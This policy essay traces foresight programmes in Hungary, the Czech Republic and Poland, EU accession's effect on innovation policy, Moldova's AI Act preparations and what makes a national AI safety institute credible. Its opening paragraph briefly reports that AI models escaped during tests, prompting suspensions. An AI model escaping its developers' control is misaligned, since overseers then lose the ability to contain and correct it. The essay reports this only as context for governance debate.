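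The argument has already had a small trial. In June 2026 Chatham House described the alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model as a "rare window" for middle powers, because officials were paying attention, the threat was visible and companies were willing to talk. It advised these states to coordinate instead of each trading data or energy for access to one superpower's models. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were later suspended, and models from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped during tests.

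Governments responded within months, which is evidence for the Chatham House view. The Call mentions the accidents, and France, Britain and Japan all signed the Paris text after staying out of the Call. But the same events made access to American models more valuable. The EU negotiated with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to their cyber models, and other governments had reason to seek similar deals. A crisis can increase the benefits of cooperation, but it can also increase the value of a separate deal with the superpower that controls the best defences.

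None of the autumn agreements provides the treaty text, emergency mandates or money that Wilkinson and colleagues recommend. The next chance to prepare them comes in 2027, when Britain holds the G20 presidency. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global agreement on AI, and Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argues that Britain should help middle powers to cooperate. This will be difficult within the G20, which works by consensus and includes both the United States and China. A smaller group could write the treaty text in parallel with the G20 talks, test the reporting channels with minor incidents, and have a treaty ready to sign if an accident changes the American or Chinese government's position.

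## What participatory foresight built in Hungary and its neighbours

Testing models, editing standards and drafting treaty text require public institutions that can think beyond the next election. Hungary tried to build some of that ability in 1997 with its Technology Foresight Programme (TEP), the first full-scale national foresight exercise in a transition economy. Participatory foresight is an organised process in which experts, firms, officials and others work out possible long-term futures and use them to identify policy choices. TEP encouraged longer-term thinking and produced text that ministries used years later. But few of its recommendations led directly to action, mainly because no part of the government was waiting for them.

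### Why a country leaving central planning ran a foresight programme

In the first years after 1989, Hungarian governments disliked long-term planning because the communist regime had practised it, according to the European Environment Agency's *Annex 5 — Hungary country case study* (2011). They also had more urgent problems. *Foresight in CEE Countries* (Havas and Keenan, 2008) compared six former communist countries and found that short-term problems took up most of their effort until the mid or late 1990s.

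By 1997 Hungary had sold most of its state-owned firms and banks, its economy was growing, and unemployment was falling from a peak of 12%. The economist Attila Havas directed TEP and has written much of the literature on it. Havas (2000) argued in *Foresight in a small country in transition* that it was time to think about the longer term, because Hungary was still shaping its main institutions and was about to join the European Union.

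Participants in a foresight exercise compare several possible futures and consider what would lead to each, whereas a central plan sets one target. The region's history of central planning made this difference hard to explain. Some engineers and scientists thought foresight was a new form of central planning, so they wanted to agree on one future and get money for it. Others made the same assumption and rejected foresight at once.

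Havas (2011), in *Governing policy processes and foresight*, argues that foreign foresight reports describe the leading technologies but don't analyse a small country's own strengths and weaknesses. Hungary could have read the British, German or Japanese reports at almost no cost, but it would not have got that analysis from them. Havas calls an exercise participatory only if it involves at least two different groups, such as researchers and business people, circulates its early results to outsiders, and asks them for their reactions.

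### How TEP worked

The National Committee for Technological Development (OMFB), the government agency for science and technology policy, paid for TEP but did not run it, and none of its officials sat on the steering group or the panels. *Evolving foresight in a small transition economy* (Havas, 2003) gives "socio-psychological" reasons for leaving control to experts outside government. Presumably a state-run exercise about the future would have looked too much like the old planning office. In Britain's first programme, by contrast, the head of the government's science office chaired the steering group.

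Preparation took six months, from October 1997 to March 1998. The organisers studied foreign programmes, held seminars around the country, and asked chambers of commerce and scientific associations to nominate panel members. They also appointed a steering group of 19, mostly industrialists and academics with close business contacts.

Seven panels started work in April 1998, covering human resources, health, information technology and media, the natural and built environment, manufacturing, farming and food, and transport. The panels and the steering group had about 200 members in total. The subjects were deliberately broad. For example, the health panel dealt with hospitals and biology as well as medicines, and the human resources panel took on employment, which Havas had not seen in any other country's programme.

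The panels needed a shared picture of the wider economy and society, and suggested that TEP produce one. In autumn 1998 a group of experts drafted macro-scenarios for the whole country, which the steering group and other experts then discussed for several months. TEP considered eight combinations and developed three.

| | Hungary pursues an active strategy | Hungary drifts |
|---|---|---|
| The world changes little | It integrates on good terms and builds a knowledge-intensive economy | Multinationals draw it into low-skill, low-wage work |
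| The world changes fundamentally | It finds a place in a new "green" world economy | Not developed |

The empty cell is a weakness, because a government probably most needs a warning about drifting through a period of great change. The panels had drafted their own futures by September or October 1998, before the macro-scenarios were ready, and found it difficult to reconcile the two.

The environment panel, for example, asked whether the EU's environmental programmes would succeed and whether Hungary would make sustainable development a priority. In its "East of Eden" scenario, the EU succeeded but Hungary did not make the effort, so pollution barely fell. In "Weed and concrete", both failed and heavy industry revived.

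In a Delphi survey, experts answer questions in repeated rounds and see the group's earlier answers before each new round. Each TEP panel wrote 60 to 80 statements about possible developments. Suppose one statement was that most Hungarian hospitals would share patient records electronically. Respondents would state how much they knew about the subject, when they expected this to happen, if ever, and how it would affect the economy, society and the environment. They would also compare Hungary with advanced European countries, identify obstacles such as cost or a lack of skills, and choose between developing the technology at home and buying it.

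About 1,400 people had returned the first-round questionnaire by May 1999. In an early count of 1,305 questionnaires, roughly a fifth came from private companies and nearly two-fifths from academic research institutes. Depending on the panel, 6% to 13% of respondents were under 40, although the survey was about a future in which younger people would spend their careers.

The panels' respondents rated their own expertise, on average, between 2.0 ("casually acquainted") and 2.7 (nearly "familiar") on a five-point scale. The fields were so broad that few people could have been expert in every statement, but a government would still have been wrong to treat the panels' average answers as expert judgment.

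TEP published eight final reports, one from each panel and one from the steering group. They contained 22 panel scenarios and about 100 recommendations. The steering group made 22 recommendations of its own and decided not to rank them, so a minister who could fund only a few couldn't tell which ones the group considered most important.

### What the 2004 evaluation found

The Ministry of Education later invited an international panel to judge the programme. The resulting report, *Evaluation of the Hungarian Technology Foresight Programme (TEP)* (2004), came from PREST, a research institute at the University of Manchester. The evaluators sent a questionnaire to 178 people, and 62 replied. They also interviewed 22 senior figures and read translations of many TEP documents.

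Ninety percent of respondents rated TEP's macro-scenarios (also called macro-visions) useful or very useful, compared with 84% for the workshops, 83% for the panels and 70% for the Delphi survey. The panels had added more statements to the Delphi than the organisers advised, so it was slow to fill in and fewer people responded. The panels then made little use of the data, partly because it arrived late and partly because few people could analyse it well. Writing the statements may have been the most valuable part of the survey, because it made each panel decide what it thought.

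The respondents were less impressed with the results:

| Effect | Respondents who called it high or very high | Respondents who called it low or very low |
|---|---|---|
| Longer-term perspectives | 35 of 57 | 11 of 57 |
| Thinking across disciplines | 26 of 55 | 18 of 55 |
| Changes in public policy | 12 of 53 | 23 of 53 |
| Larger research budgets | 11 of 54 | 31 of 54 |
| Different research budget priorities | 10 of 52 | 23 of 52 |
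| New networks | 8 of 51 | 24 of 51 |
| New directions in public research | 7 of 53 | 26 of 53 |
| New directions in industrial research | 5 of 51 | 32 of 51 |

Only 6 of 59 respondents believed the government had implemented the recommendations effectively, and none chose "very effectively". The European Environment Agency was too generous when it later summarised the evaluation as finding that TEP had largely achieved its objectives. Just 3 of 52 respondents thought TEP had done well at helping Hungarian firms compete, which was one of its stated aims. It did better at producing policy recommendations, for which 32 of 56 gave it a high mark.

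The survey went mostly to people who had worked on the programme. Two-thirds of the respondents had sat on a panel or the steering group, and nearly three-quarters had given TEP more than ten days of their time. At least 13 of the 22 interviewees had also held a post in it. People who have spent weeks on something tend to want it to have mattered, and those who replied may have been the most enthusiastic. The 35 who saw a strong effect on long-term thinking are about a fifth of the 178 people who received the questionnaire, and the views of the 116 who did not reply are unknown.

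The same bias makes the poor marks more believable, because these respondents had reason to be generous. The figure for industrial research calls for some caution. Only four respondents worked in industry and one more in a small research company, so most of those who saw no effect on companies' laboratories were judging from outside.

### Why the recommendations had no owner

Hungary changed government in 1998, just as the panels were starting, and again in 2002. In 2000 the government merged OMFB into the Ministry of Education. By the time the reports were ready, OMFB, which had commissioned them, was no longer independent, and TEP had no obvious champion among ministers.

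Parliamentary committees discussed the reports, and TEP's organisers presented them to the Prime Minister's Office and to planning officials from several ministries, so PREST does not blame a lack of publicity. None of these bodies had asked the questions the reports addressed, so none felt obliged to act on the findings. Even if OMFB had not changed, it would have struggled to act on many of the recommendations, because they concerned health, transport or taxes, over which it had little power.

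Industry took little part for several reasons. Foreign companies owned many of the larger firms and set their technology strategies abroad, while small firms were focused on staying in business. Some business people had joined earlier discussions with the government in the 1990s and lost interest when nothing followed. TEP's general questions about national policy may also have bored firms that wanted to know which technologies to buy. The organisers tried to set up a finance panel but gave up because banks and insurers were not interested.

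Keeping officials out contributed to the problem, because civil servants who had helped write the recommendations would have had some reason to defend them. But the European Environment Agency counts the panels' autonomy as a strength, since it protected their work from political changes. Independence probably helped TEP finish its reports under a new government but also left it with nobody to carry out the recommendations.

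### TEP text in later policy

The evaluators at first thought the government had ignored most of the recommendations or used them only indirectly. They became more positive after looking more closely, because interviewees kept pointing to places where TEP's work had reappeared.

One interviewee said the health ministry's national programme contained exact sentences from TEP, and another recognised many TEP passages in the transport policy. Parliament adopted an environment programme with scenarios based on TEP's, and the government introduced taxes on emissions and energy that the environment panel had suggested. Interviewees also attributed the content of a new law to the information technology panel. The agriculture ministry discussed its panel's proposals but used none of them.

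Havas, Schartinger and Weber (2010), in *The impact of foresight on innovation policy-making*, report that the National Development Plan for 2004–2006 relied heavily on the macro-scenarios for its broad vision. Hungary's first strategy for science, technology and innovation also referred to them explicitly. The government approved that strategy in March 2007, nearly ten years after the foresight programme's launch.

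PREST describes TEP as a "reservoir of knowledge" that reached policy unevenly. Sometimes a former panel member brought an idea to a ministry. At other times an official with a deadline used a well-written page from TEP on hospitals or roads.

Copied text shows that officials had read the reports, but the policy might have been the same without them. A ministry that had already decided to tax emissions could have borrowed TEP's wording for convenience. The evaluators warn that TEP reflected Hungary's policy debate as well as starting parts of it. But because the borrowings were so specific, they conclude that TEP "almost certainly extended" thinking on many issues.

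TEP's effect on policy is also hard to measure because the people who lead foresight exercises often advise ministries too. A health expert on a TEP panel might have given the minister the same advice without the programme. Havas and colleagues accept this, but argue that a vision many groups have worked out together is more likely to be carried out than one person's idea. That is reasonable, though Havas was defending a programme he had run. The evidence that TEP itself changed policy is therefore suggestive for health, transport and the environment, and weak everywhere else.

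### The Czech exercise of 2001

The Czech Republic used foresight for a much narrower purpose. Its Ministry of Education, Youth and Sports was planning a national research programme. According to Klusacek's *Technology foresight in the Czech Republic*, the exercise aimed to choose the programme's funding priorities and work out how to manage it.

Technology Centre AS CR's *National Research Programme I* describes how the centre, part of the Czech Academy of Sciences, ran the foresight exercise over 12 months in 2001. The ministry formally appointed 18 panels of 15 to 20 experts each. Fourteen covered fields such as chemicals or transport, and three covered wider matters such as training researchers. The last panel designed the programme's management, so the organisers were planning implementation while the other panels were still choosing topics.

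The panels then had to discard most of their ideas:

1. They began with about 600 research directions that they considered important.
2. A vote over the internet reduced the list to about 250.
3. A working group of panel chairs, panel secretaries and other experts identified directions that crossed disciplines and selected the 90 it considered most relevant to the country's economic and social needs.

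In May 2002 the government considered the proposal and asked for an amended version by the end of the year. According to Technology Centre AS CR's *Working Session on the Preparation of the National Research Programme (NRP)* (2002), officials from several ministries worked on it for four days in July with the government's research council, the Academy of Sciences and the centre. Floods in August delayed the work, and the government adopted the programme in March 2003, to run in 2004 and 2005.

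Technology Centre AS CR started a second round of the foresight exercise to prepare the next national research programme, building on the results of 2001. In late 2006 the centre was working on a third round with the same ministry and the research council.

This is a better record of implementation than TEP's, but the account comes from the organisation that did the work. It shows that the government adopted the list, but not whether those 90 directions led to better research than a committee of professors would have chosen. Voting can also favour fields with many researchers over small new ones.

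### Poland 2020

Poland's science minister proposed a national foresight programme in 2003, and a pilot on health research began that year. The main programme, "Poland 2020", did not start until December 2006 because the government had changed. The European Environment Agency's *Annex 7 — Poland country case study* (2011) puts the programme's budget at €1.3 million. About 350 experts sat on its panels, and about 2,500 more answered two rounds of a Delphi survey.

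The programme produced five scenarios, ranging from "Cool Polonia", in which everything goes well, to "Collapse". It also identified 114 major subject areas and 680 research and development priorities, too many for any ministry to treat as priorities. The Czech panels had started with a list almost as long but cut it by 85%.

Successive Polish governments had also written more than 400 strategic documents in recent years. Many contradicted each other, and later governments tended to ignore them, so a new list of priorities was unlikely to stand out.

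The science ministry had a unit for the programme but later closed its foresight department, and no other body took over the work. The ministry planned a separate EU-funded project, starting in 2010, to study how to put the results into practice. In the Czech exercise, a panel had dealt with that question from the beginning.

The programme encouraged imitation. Poland followed it with 10 regional and 13 sectoral foresight studies, also with EU support. These studies did not necessarily lead to better decisions, and foresight seems not to have become well established in central government. Much later, SGI Network, which assesses how well countries are governed, found that foresight was still not consistently a basic skill in Polish government.

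### Whether a defined client made the difference

PREST's main lesson from TEP is that foresight needs "a clear and consistent client base", meaning organisations that have a decision to make and want help with it. The evaluators thought it was too early for Hungary to repeat a broad exercise and suggested waiting until perhaps ten years after the original. In the meantime, they favoured a shorter list of key technologies for the country's new Technology and Innovation Fund, which would have to decide what to fund. The Czechs had done something similar, and Klusacek, who headed the Technology Centre, sat on the five-member evaluation panel. His presence might have made the Czech approach look more attractive, but the diagnosis of TEP's problem rests on Hungarian evidence.

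For comparison, Malta ran its foresight exercise from 2002 to 2004, while preparing to join the EU, and aimed from the start to get specific text into its national development plan. Britain divided its second programme into projects, including one on flooding for the ministry in charge of flood defence.

| Exercise | Intended user | Question | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary, from 1997 | None with power over most of the results | How to improve quality of life and competitiveness | Indirect use in several policies, often years later |
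| Czech Republic, 2001 | Education ministry | What a new research programme should fund | Government adopted an amended list in March 2003 |
| Poland, 2006–2008 | Science ministry | Research priorities to 2020 | 680 priorities, then the ministry closed its foresight department |
| Malta, 2002–2004 | Authors of the national development plan | A vision for 2010 in computing and education | An updated research and innovation strategy |
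| Britain, flooding, from 2002 | Flood defence ministry | How to manage long-term flood risk | Ministry used it for its strategy, and the Treasury valued it in setting budgets |

The pattern supports PREST's view, but five cases can't prove it, and they differ in other ways. The exercises with clients dealt with smaller questions. One ministry can adopt a list of research topics, whereas improving the quality of life needs a dozen ministries to cooperate. The Czechs also had Hungary's experience to learn from. A Maltese official helped to write the favourable assessment of Malta's exercise.

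Poland's case shows that an organisation can pay for foresight without being able to use it. The science ministry funded the work and would have been its natural user, but it received far more priorities than it could act on and then dissolved the team that understood them. A useful client has a budget to divide or a law to write by a set date, and keeps the same staff until the job is done.

TEP's seven panels all worked under the same rules and governments, so the differences between them are informative too. The recommendation that most respondents considered important was to expand an existing health programme, so officials were already in place to receive it. No comparable part of government was responsible for manufacturing, and that panel had very little effect. Agriculture had its own ministry, but the ministry avoided strategic debate on a sensitive subject. A ministry with the right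 powers is therefore not enough if it doesn't want advice.

A client can also narrow the thinking in a foresight exercise. Several of PREST's interviewees feared that panels reporting directly to ministries would have been less free to look beyond one department's concerns. If an exercise gets too close to a politician, opponents may dismiss it. Participants in Sweden's second programme saw its final report as party-political, which damaged its credibility, and the report came out too late to influence a research bill. Havas and colleagues recommend support that is "strong" and "distant", but admit that this is hard to arrange.

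A ministry could choose the question and the deadline and promise a public reply, while an independent group chooses the panel members and writes the answer. TEP had an independent group but no question from a ministry. The Czech ministry asked a clear question but also appointed the panels, which would be riskier if the ministry's own policy on the subject were in doubt.

### What participation added

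A few good experts could have written a report on Hungary's future faster and more cheaply, without the thousand or more other people who took part in TEP. A small group of experts did draft the macro-scenarios, which were TEP's most popular product and probably its most reused, and this is awkward for supporters of participation. But the group started work because the panels wanted a common framework, and it revised the drafts extensively after others criticised them.

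Participation contributed more by bringing together people who normally worked apart. The planned economy had left strong barriers between Hungarian ministries and between disciplines. The health panel concluded that education, the environment and social background significantly affected people's health, a point that a report by doctors might have mentioned only in passing. It then pooled part of its budget with the farming and food panel, and they jointly commissioned work on healthy diets and the causes of allergies. This is consistent with the answers of the 26 respondents who saw a strong effect on thinking across disciplines.

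Participation also helped spread the results, partly because people who had sat on panels took ideas to ministries. A confidential report by five professors would have had far fewer people to pass its ideas on. But only 8 of 51 respondents saw a strong effect on the creation of new networks, which supporters of foresight often present as its main benefit. People may have used contacts they already had, or lost touch once the meetings stopped.

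TEP also trained a group of Hungarians to run panels, build scenarios and design surveys. Some of that knowledge spread abroad from October 2002, when Hungarian, Czech and British partners began helping Bulgaria and Romania start their own foresight work (Technology Centre AS CR, 2003).

In Hungary itself, foresight skills were already fading by 2004. The evaluators recommended one or more permanent research centres to preserve them, because people who run one large project and then return to other jobs soon forget how they did it. In 2011, the European Environment Agency still found little long-term thinking in most of Hungary's government. A new AI safety institute with temporary funding would also risk losing its skills.

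A later Hungarian project, NEKIFUT, ended in a similar way. In *Tools and methods for devising research infrastructure policies*, Havas (2018) studied national plans for large research facilities and found that universities and influential scientists usually proposed what they wanted and committees assessed it. NEKIFUT was the only plan that used participatory methods. Work on it stopped and restarted several times, and ended in 2015 before the plan was complete.

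## What EU accession did and did not build in science and technology policy

EU accession came with instructions, deadlines and money, and the European Commission checked the results, whereas no ministry had to follow the advice of Hungary's foresight programme. Eight countries in the region joined in 2004, Bulgaria and Romania in 2007, and Croatia in 2013. Their ministries became much better at adopting rules and managing grants. They made less progress in working out what their own economies needed, and it is hard to say how much the EU was responsible for that.

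### What accession asked of a ministry

Conditionality means making membership, money or access depend on specified reforms. In research and innovation policy, accession involved adopting EU law, reporting on progress, joining the EU's research programmes and preparing to spend its development money.

**Adopting EU law.** Every new member must adopt the *acquis*, the whole body of EU law. Most of the candidates began talks in 1998 or soon after, and the first group planned on about six years. Officials had to compare their own laws with the EU's and draft whatever was missing. Little of this concerned research, but new safety and health standards changed the companies that innovation policy was supposed to help. *The Copying Paradox* (Karo and Kattel, 2010) cites research that EU law did more to modernise the region's industry than governments' own innovation policies in the 1990s. Companies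 had to upgrade their products and factories, merge with a bigger firm or close.

The Commission reviewed each candidate every year, so ministries had to keep records that an outsider could check. The procedure has since become more formal. EU4Moldova's *Handbook on the negotiations for the accession of the Republic of Moldova* (2024) describes a screening of national law, followed by opening, interim and closing benchmarks for the policy areas under negotiation, which the EU calls "chapters".

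The EU's framework programmes award research grants by competition, and candidate countries could take part before they became members. Applicants had to find foreign partners and satisfy independent reviewers. In *Central and Eastern Europe in the EU Innovation System*, written after the 2004 enlargement, Radošević reports that all the countries had improved their research policies, particularly how they selected projects, but none systematically evaluated whether its innovation policy worked.

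The EU's structural funds pay for development in poorer regions, and the first new members could use them from 2004. A smaller programme called Phare let candidate countries practise beforehand. A ministry had to write a multi-year plan, invite applications and account for every payment. Many countries wrote their first real innovation strategies to prepare for the funds. They also set up separate agencies to manage the money, because reformers saw the old ministries as inefficient and tainted by the communist past.

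### A better direction and worse policymaking

In the 1990s most governments in the region had almost no innovation policy. They followed the Washington Consensus, a package of privatisation, open markets and tight budgets recommended by the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. They expected foreign investors to modernise industry. Central banks and finance ministries gained most of the new economic expertise.

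Suurna and Kattel (2010), in *Europeanization of innovation policy in Central and Eastern Europe*, find that the EU corrected some of these problems. They call its impact "highly positive" because it turned economic policy towards more sustainable growth. Research spending, which had fallen during the 1990s, began to rise around the time of the accession talks. The timing alone is weak evidence that the EU caused the rise, since the region's economies were also recovering.

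Suurna and Kattel also find that EU influence made other problems worse. Administrations were weak and lacked the skills for networking and long-term planning. Governments put too much faith in the "linear" idea of innovation, in which laboratory discoveries lead more or less directly to new products.

EU policymakers believed that Europe did good basic science but failed to turn it into products, a problem they called the "European paradox". The new members adopted this diagnosis and set up technology parks, start-up incubators and schemes to commercialise university research. But many of their companies did low-cost production for foreign firms and had little use for research, so the laboratories had few local customers. Trade statistics helped hide this, because a country that assembled mobile phones counted as an exporter of high technology even if all the difficult work happened elsewhere.

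### The copying paradox

Karo and Kattel, who both worked at Tallinn University of Technology, call the wider problem the copying paradox. As the region's policies came to resemble those of richer countries, its governments' ability to analyse their own problems weakened or never formed.

Their argument depends on distinguishing policy capacity, a government's ability to analyse its own problems and choose suitable policies, from administrative capacity, its ability to carry out those policies. A ministry that runs a grant competition for biotechnology companies fairly, on time and with every receipt in order has administrative capacity. If the country turns out to have only three such companies, the ministry lacked the policy capacity to find that out before launching the competition.

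Accession, in this account, favoured administration over analysis for several reasons:

1. The EU supplied both the goals and the models for reaching them, and governments were in a hurry to join. Officials studied whether they could carry out a policy more often than whether their country needed it.
2. The new agencies existed mainly to manage EU money and had almost no part in designing policy.
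3. Most grant schemes were open to companies in every industry, partly because of how governments understood the EU's limits on state aid. An agency could run such a scheme without knowing any industry well.
4. Schemes multiplied and overlapped. Karo and Kattel cite studies of Estonia, which had one of the region's most advanced systems, where similar programmes with unclear goals made coordination more expensive.

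They expect administrative capacity to eventually suffer too, because officials spend more and more time coordinating schemes nobody would have designed that way.

Karo and Kattel offer limited evidence for their argument. They describe their account of the causes as tentative and rely largely on other people's country reports. They have no measurements of policy capacity before and after accession, and no comparison with similar countries that stayed outside the EU. *Industrial Restructuring and Innovation Policy in Central and Eastern Europe since 1990* (Reinert, Kattel and Suurna, 2009) also criticises the use of separate agencies where the administration was already weak, but Kattel co-wrote both papers, so it is hardly independent confirmation.

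Radošević, who comes from outside that group, shared some of its worries, for example that science parks built without regard to local demand would depend on foreign money and barely survive. Radošević was still quite optimistic and expected accession to make policymaking more open and less bureaucratic, as it seemed to have done in Greece.

### Estonia and Romania

Estonia has the region's best record in innovation and Romania its worst. An index of national innovation capacity for 2000 (based on Radošević's work and reproduced by Karo and Kattel) covers 24 countries that were then EU members or candidates. Estonia came 11th, ahead of Italy and Spain, and Romania came last. *Toward Innovation-driven Growth* (Zavarská, Bykova and colleagues, 2024), a report from the Vienna Institute for International Economic Studies, lists the countries' ranks in the 2023 Global Innovation Index, which covers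 132 economies.

| Country | Place among the ten, 2000 | Place among the ten, 2023 | World rank, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 1 | 1 | 16 |
| Czech Republic | 2 | 2 | 31 |
| Slovenia | 3 | 3 | 33 |
| Hungary | 4 | 5 | 35 |
| Lithuania | 5 | 4 | 34 |
| Latvia, Poland, Slovakia | 6 to 8 | 6, 8, 9 | 37, 41, 45 |
| Bulgaria | 9 | 7 | 38 |
| Romania | 10 | 10 | 47 |

The table leaves out Croatia, which the earlier index did not cover. It groups three countries because the chart for 2000 uses Poland's name twice. The two indices measure different things, so comparing them can't establish how much any country improved, but the order of the countries hardly changed. The rank correlation is about 0.93, where 1 would mean exactly the same order.

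Estonia already led the region four years before it joined the EU, so membership can't be the main reason for its lead. Romania was last before most of the copying of the 2000s happened, so that copying can't be the main reason for its position. A ranking of the ten countries against each other would not show whether accession helped or hurt them all.

How the countries borrowed foreign schemes doesn't explain their rankings well either. Radošević classed Estonia, Hungary and Slovenia as "active learners" and the rest as passive ones, and found that only Hungary and Slovenia adjusted what they borrowed to local weaknesses. Yet Slovenia stayed third and Hungary slipped a place, while the Czech Republic, a passive learner, stayed second. These rankings mostly measure companies and universities, though, so a ministry could have become much better at analysis without its country rising in them.

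Research spending is a more direct test, since governments control part of it. All the region's governments set out to raise it, influenced by an EU target of 3% of GDP. Zavarská and colleagues report that only Slovenia and the Czech Republic had reached 2%, while Romania, Bulgaria, Latvia and Slovakia were still below 1%. Radošević had noticed early on that countries adopted the aim but not always measures that could achieve it.

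### Smart specialisation

The EU's next big requirement involved the kind of analysis that governments were bad at. For the 2014–2020 budget period, it made regional funding conditional on a smart specialisation strategy, in which a region chooses a few fields where it has some strength and concentrates public research and innovation money on them. Authorities were supposed to choose the fields through "entrepreneurial discovery", in which companies, universities and officials work out together where the region could succeed. The process has a lot in common with Hungary's foresight programme, except that this time funding depended on the result.

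Karo and Kattel (2015), in *Economic development and evolving state capacities in Central and Eastern Europe*, describe this as the third round of outside conditions, after the Washington Consensus and accession. They point out that the regions with the most to learn from the process were the least able to run it. In richer regions, companies and universities already exchange ideas. In most of Central and Eastern Europe, officials had to start these exchanges, and they tended to handle them the same way as their other work.

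In Estonia, two ministries ran the work and others hardly took part. The two ministries gave the search for priorities to a state development fund that employed former entrepreneurs. The people consulted mostly approved choices that officials had already made, namely information technology, health technology and better use of resources. Slovenia had a stronger tradition of negotiating economic policy with industry. But the banking crisis delayed its strategy, ministries settled many of the principles in private, and in 2014 a central government office took over to speed up the process.

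The Czech Republic offers the most useful comparison because it had to add 14 regional strategies to its national one, all under the same government and EU rules. Only South Moravia and Prague built theirs from the bottom up. South Moravia had run its own research policy for years, and Prague had strong companies to work with. Other regions copied their institutions and ended up with similar, broad priorities, because they lacked the experience and local partners that made the originals work. Since copying failed even between regions of one country, the main problem can't be that the models come from Brussels.

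Short deadlines made all this worse, and Karo and Kattel write that smart specialisation was becoming rushed. They were writing while most countries were still drafting their strategies, so their study covers planning but not how the investments turned out. They recommend paying industry associations to do some of the analysis and giving agencies room to experiment and fail. Agencies had been getting credit for spending EU money quickly, which encouraged safe projects and simple rules.

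### Other explanations

Demand for research is weak in large part because foreign companies took over many of the region's factories and kept most of their research at headquarters in Western Europe. Zavarská and colleagues find advanced technology mainly on "islands" inside multinationals' plants, where local firms can learn little from it. *Does Innovation Policy Matter in a Transition Country?* (Havas, 2002) describes a similar gap in Hungary between efficient foreign-owned exporters and small domestic firms with obsolete equipment.

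No ministry could have ordered a German carmaker to move its laboratory to Slovakia. But Zavarská and colleagues argue that the East Asian tiger economies also started with multinationals and exports, and used industrial policy to build world-class companies. If they are right, foreign ownership doesn't excuse a government for being unable to analyse its economy, and makes that ability more valuable.

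Low budgets are also part of the explanation. Hungary's research funding reached its lowest level in 1995 and 1996, during a harsh austerity programme. Havas suspects that politicians consider a new policy only when they have extra money, because moving existing funds would hurt groups with strong bargaining power. EU funds later provided extra money, but the overlapping schemes and poor coordination remained. Outside money can also encourage copying. Slovenia used to plan its own economic strategy alongside the one for EU funds, but after the financial crisis it had to rely mostly on EU money for development.

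The effect of emigration is harder to test. Membership let scientists and officials earn far more in Western Europe, and ministries lose analytical capacity when their analysts leave. However, researchers had identified the weak links between science and industry by the late 1990s, before people from the region could work freely in the EU. Research institutes had already lost many of their staff to budget cuts. Emigration after 2004 therefore can't have started the decline, though it probably slowed the recovery.

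Hungary's decisions between 1995 and 2000, which the EU did not force on it, also suggest that governments sometimes had policy capacity and chose not to use it. In 1995 OMFB, the technology agency that later paid for the foresight programme, drafted a policy that listed and answered the usual objections to it. The Prime Minister's Office blocked further discussion, so the draft never reached the cabinet. OMFB's staff wrote another strategy in 1999, but the agency lost its independence weeks later and the new leadership ignored the document. In 2000 the government instead adopted five national research programmes so broad that, according to Havas, almost any experienced researcher could fit a project into one of them.

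The copying paradox is therefore best read as a warning about what accession fails to build. The claim that EU models destroyed an existing ability is much weaker, because most of these governments had little innovation policy to begin with and at least one ignored its own experts.

### Moldova and the EU AI Act

Today's candidates face the same tasks and must adopt one more law. Moldova became a candidate in June 2022 and formally opened talks two years later. By 13 October 2026, Moldova and Ukraine were negotiating on 24 of 33 chapters, according to The New Union Post's *Ukraine and Moldova are 9 steps away from the EU final stage* (2026). The chapters opened that day include digital transformation. EU4Moldova, an information site on the talks, rates Moldova's readiness in that chapter at 20 out of 50 and in the free movement of goods at 30.

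The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it will apply directly once Moldova joins. Before then, Moldova has to build the institutions that will apply it. Ciobanu's *#EUexplained. Artificial Intelligence* lists the main tasks as naming a national authority, adopting detailed rules and setting penalties. Public bodies will also have to assess how a high-risk AI system affects people's rights before they use it. The government wants to finish most of the preparation between 2025 and 2027. In April 2026 it set up a council of ministries to coordinate the work, and choosing an authority is one of the council's priorities.

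Moldova will not learn to test frontier models from this work, even if it meets every requirement. The Commission's AI Office supervises those models, while national authorities deal mainly with products such as hiring software.

Moldova suspended drafting of its own AI law in 2026 because the European Commission advised it to wait. Rudenco, in *European Commission Delays AI Law Adoption in Moldova*, quotes Michelle Iliev, the state secretary in charge, who said the EU was going to simplify the AI Act and there was "no point in making a double effort". Moldova also postponed a related law on data. The advice was sensible, since the EU amended the Act that July and Moldova would have had to rewrite parts of a new law. It also shows how far Brussels controls the content and timing of Moldova's AI law.

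Other signs fit the older pattern. In its common position of June 2026 on the first group of chapters, the EU encourages Moldova to develop policies and instruments "as close as possible to those of the EU" even before it joins. The Government of Moldova, in its own negotiating position, plans to keep relying on EU support and expertise to prepare its administration. The Commission also still focuses mainly on implementation. In its November 2026 report, it praised the pace of reform but warned that passing laws is not enough unless they are applied effectively, according to PRO TV Chișinău's *Republica Moldova a făcut progrese în drumul spre UE* (2026). A ministry could fully address that criticism without examining which uses of AI cause harm in Moldova.

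Moldova has also shown some signs of independent thinking. It published a white paper on AI in October 2024, and UNESCO helped it assess how ready the country was. The government is preparing a national AI programme for 2026–2030, which Rudenco says in *Moldova plans national AI strategy for 2026–2030* should turn the country from a passive consumer of technology into a developer. That ambition is Moldova's own, but it sounds a lot like the technology parks of the 2000s, which were often planned without establishing who would buy their products. The new programme will need to identify its buyers.

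Moldova has neither an AI law nor an AI authority yet, so it is too early to say whether it will repeat the copying paradox. But the pressure to hurry is growing. OSW's *Mołdawia przed Ukrainą na ścieżce akcesyjnej do UE* (2026) reports that the EU's enlargement commissioner, Marta Kos, told Moldova's parliament in November to expect a positive assessment of its rule-of-law reforms soon, which would allow Moldova to start closing accession chapters.

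Moldovan officials can use the pause in drafting for work that doesn't depend on the final text. They could find out which AI systems hospitals, banks and ministries already use, and test the most important ones in Romanian and Russian. Moldova would need those results whatever the EU decides, and no other government is likely to produce them.

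## What makes a national AI safety institute credible

If a country like Moldova wants its own test results, it needs a body that can produce them and that others have reason to believe. Britain founded its AI Security Institute in November 2023, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar organisations in ten other countries, often set up with British help. A government can announce an institute quickly, but making it credible takes longer. Central Europe's experience with foresight and EU accession suggests four conditions for credibility, all of which an outsider can check.

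### Four conditions

| Condition | What happened without it | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| A client obliged to respond | Hungary's foresight programme made about 100 recommendations that no ministry had asked for | Does a written rule say who receives a serious finding and when they must reply? |
| Survival of a change of government | Hungary's technology agency lost its independence, and Poland's main foresight programme started years late | Has the institute kept its money and main tasks under a new government? If it is too young, does its funding run past the next election? |
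| Staff who can analyse | Czech regions copied each other's institutions and ended up with similar, broad priorities | Has the institute designed a test for a problem at home, or published a result that contradicted a developer or a foreign institute? |
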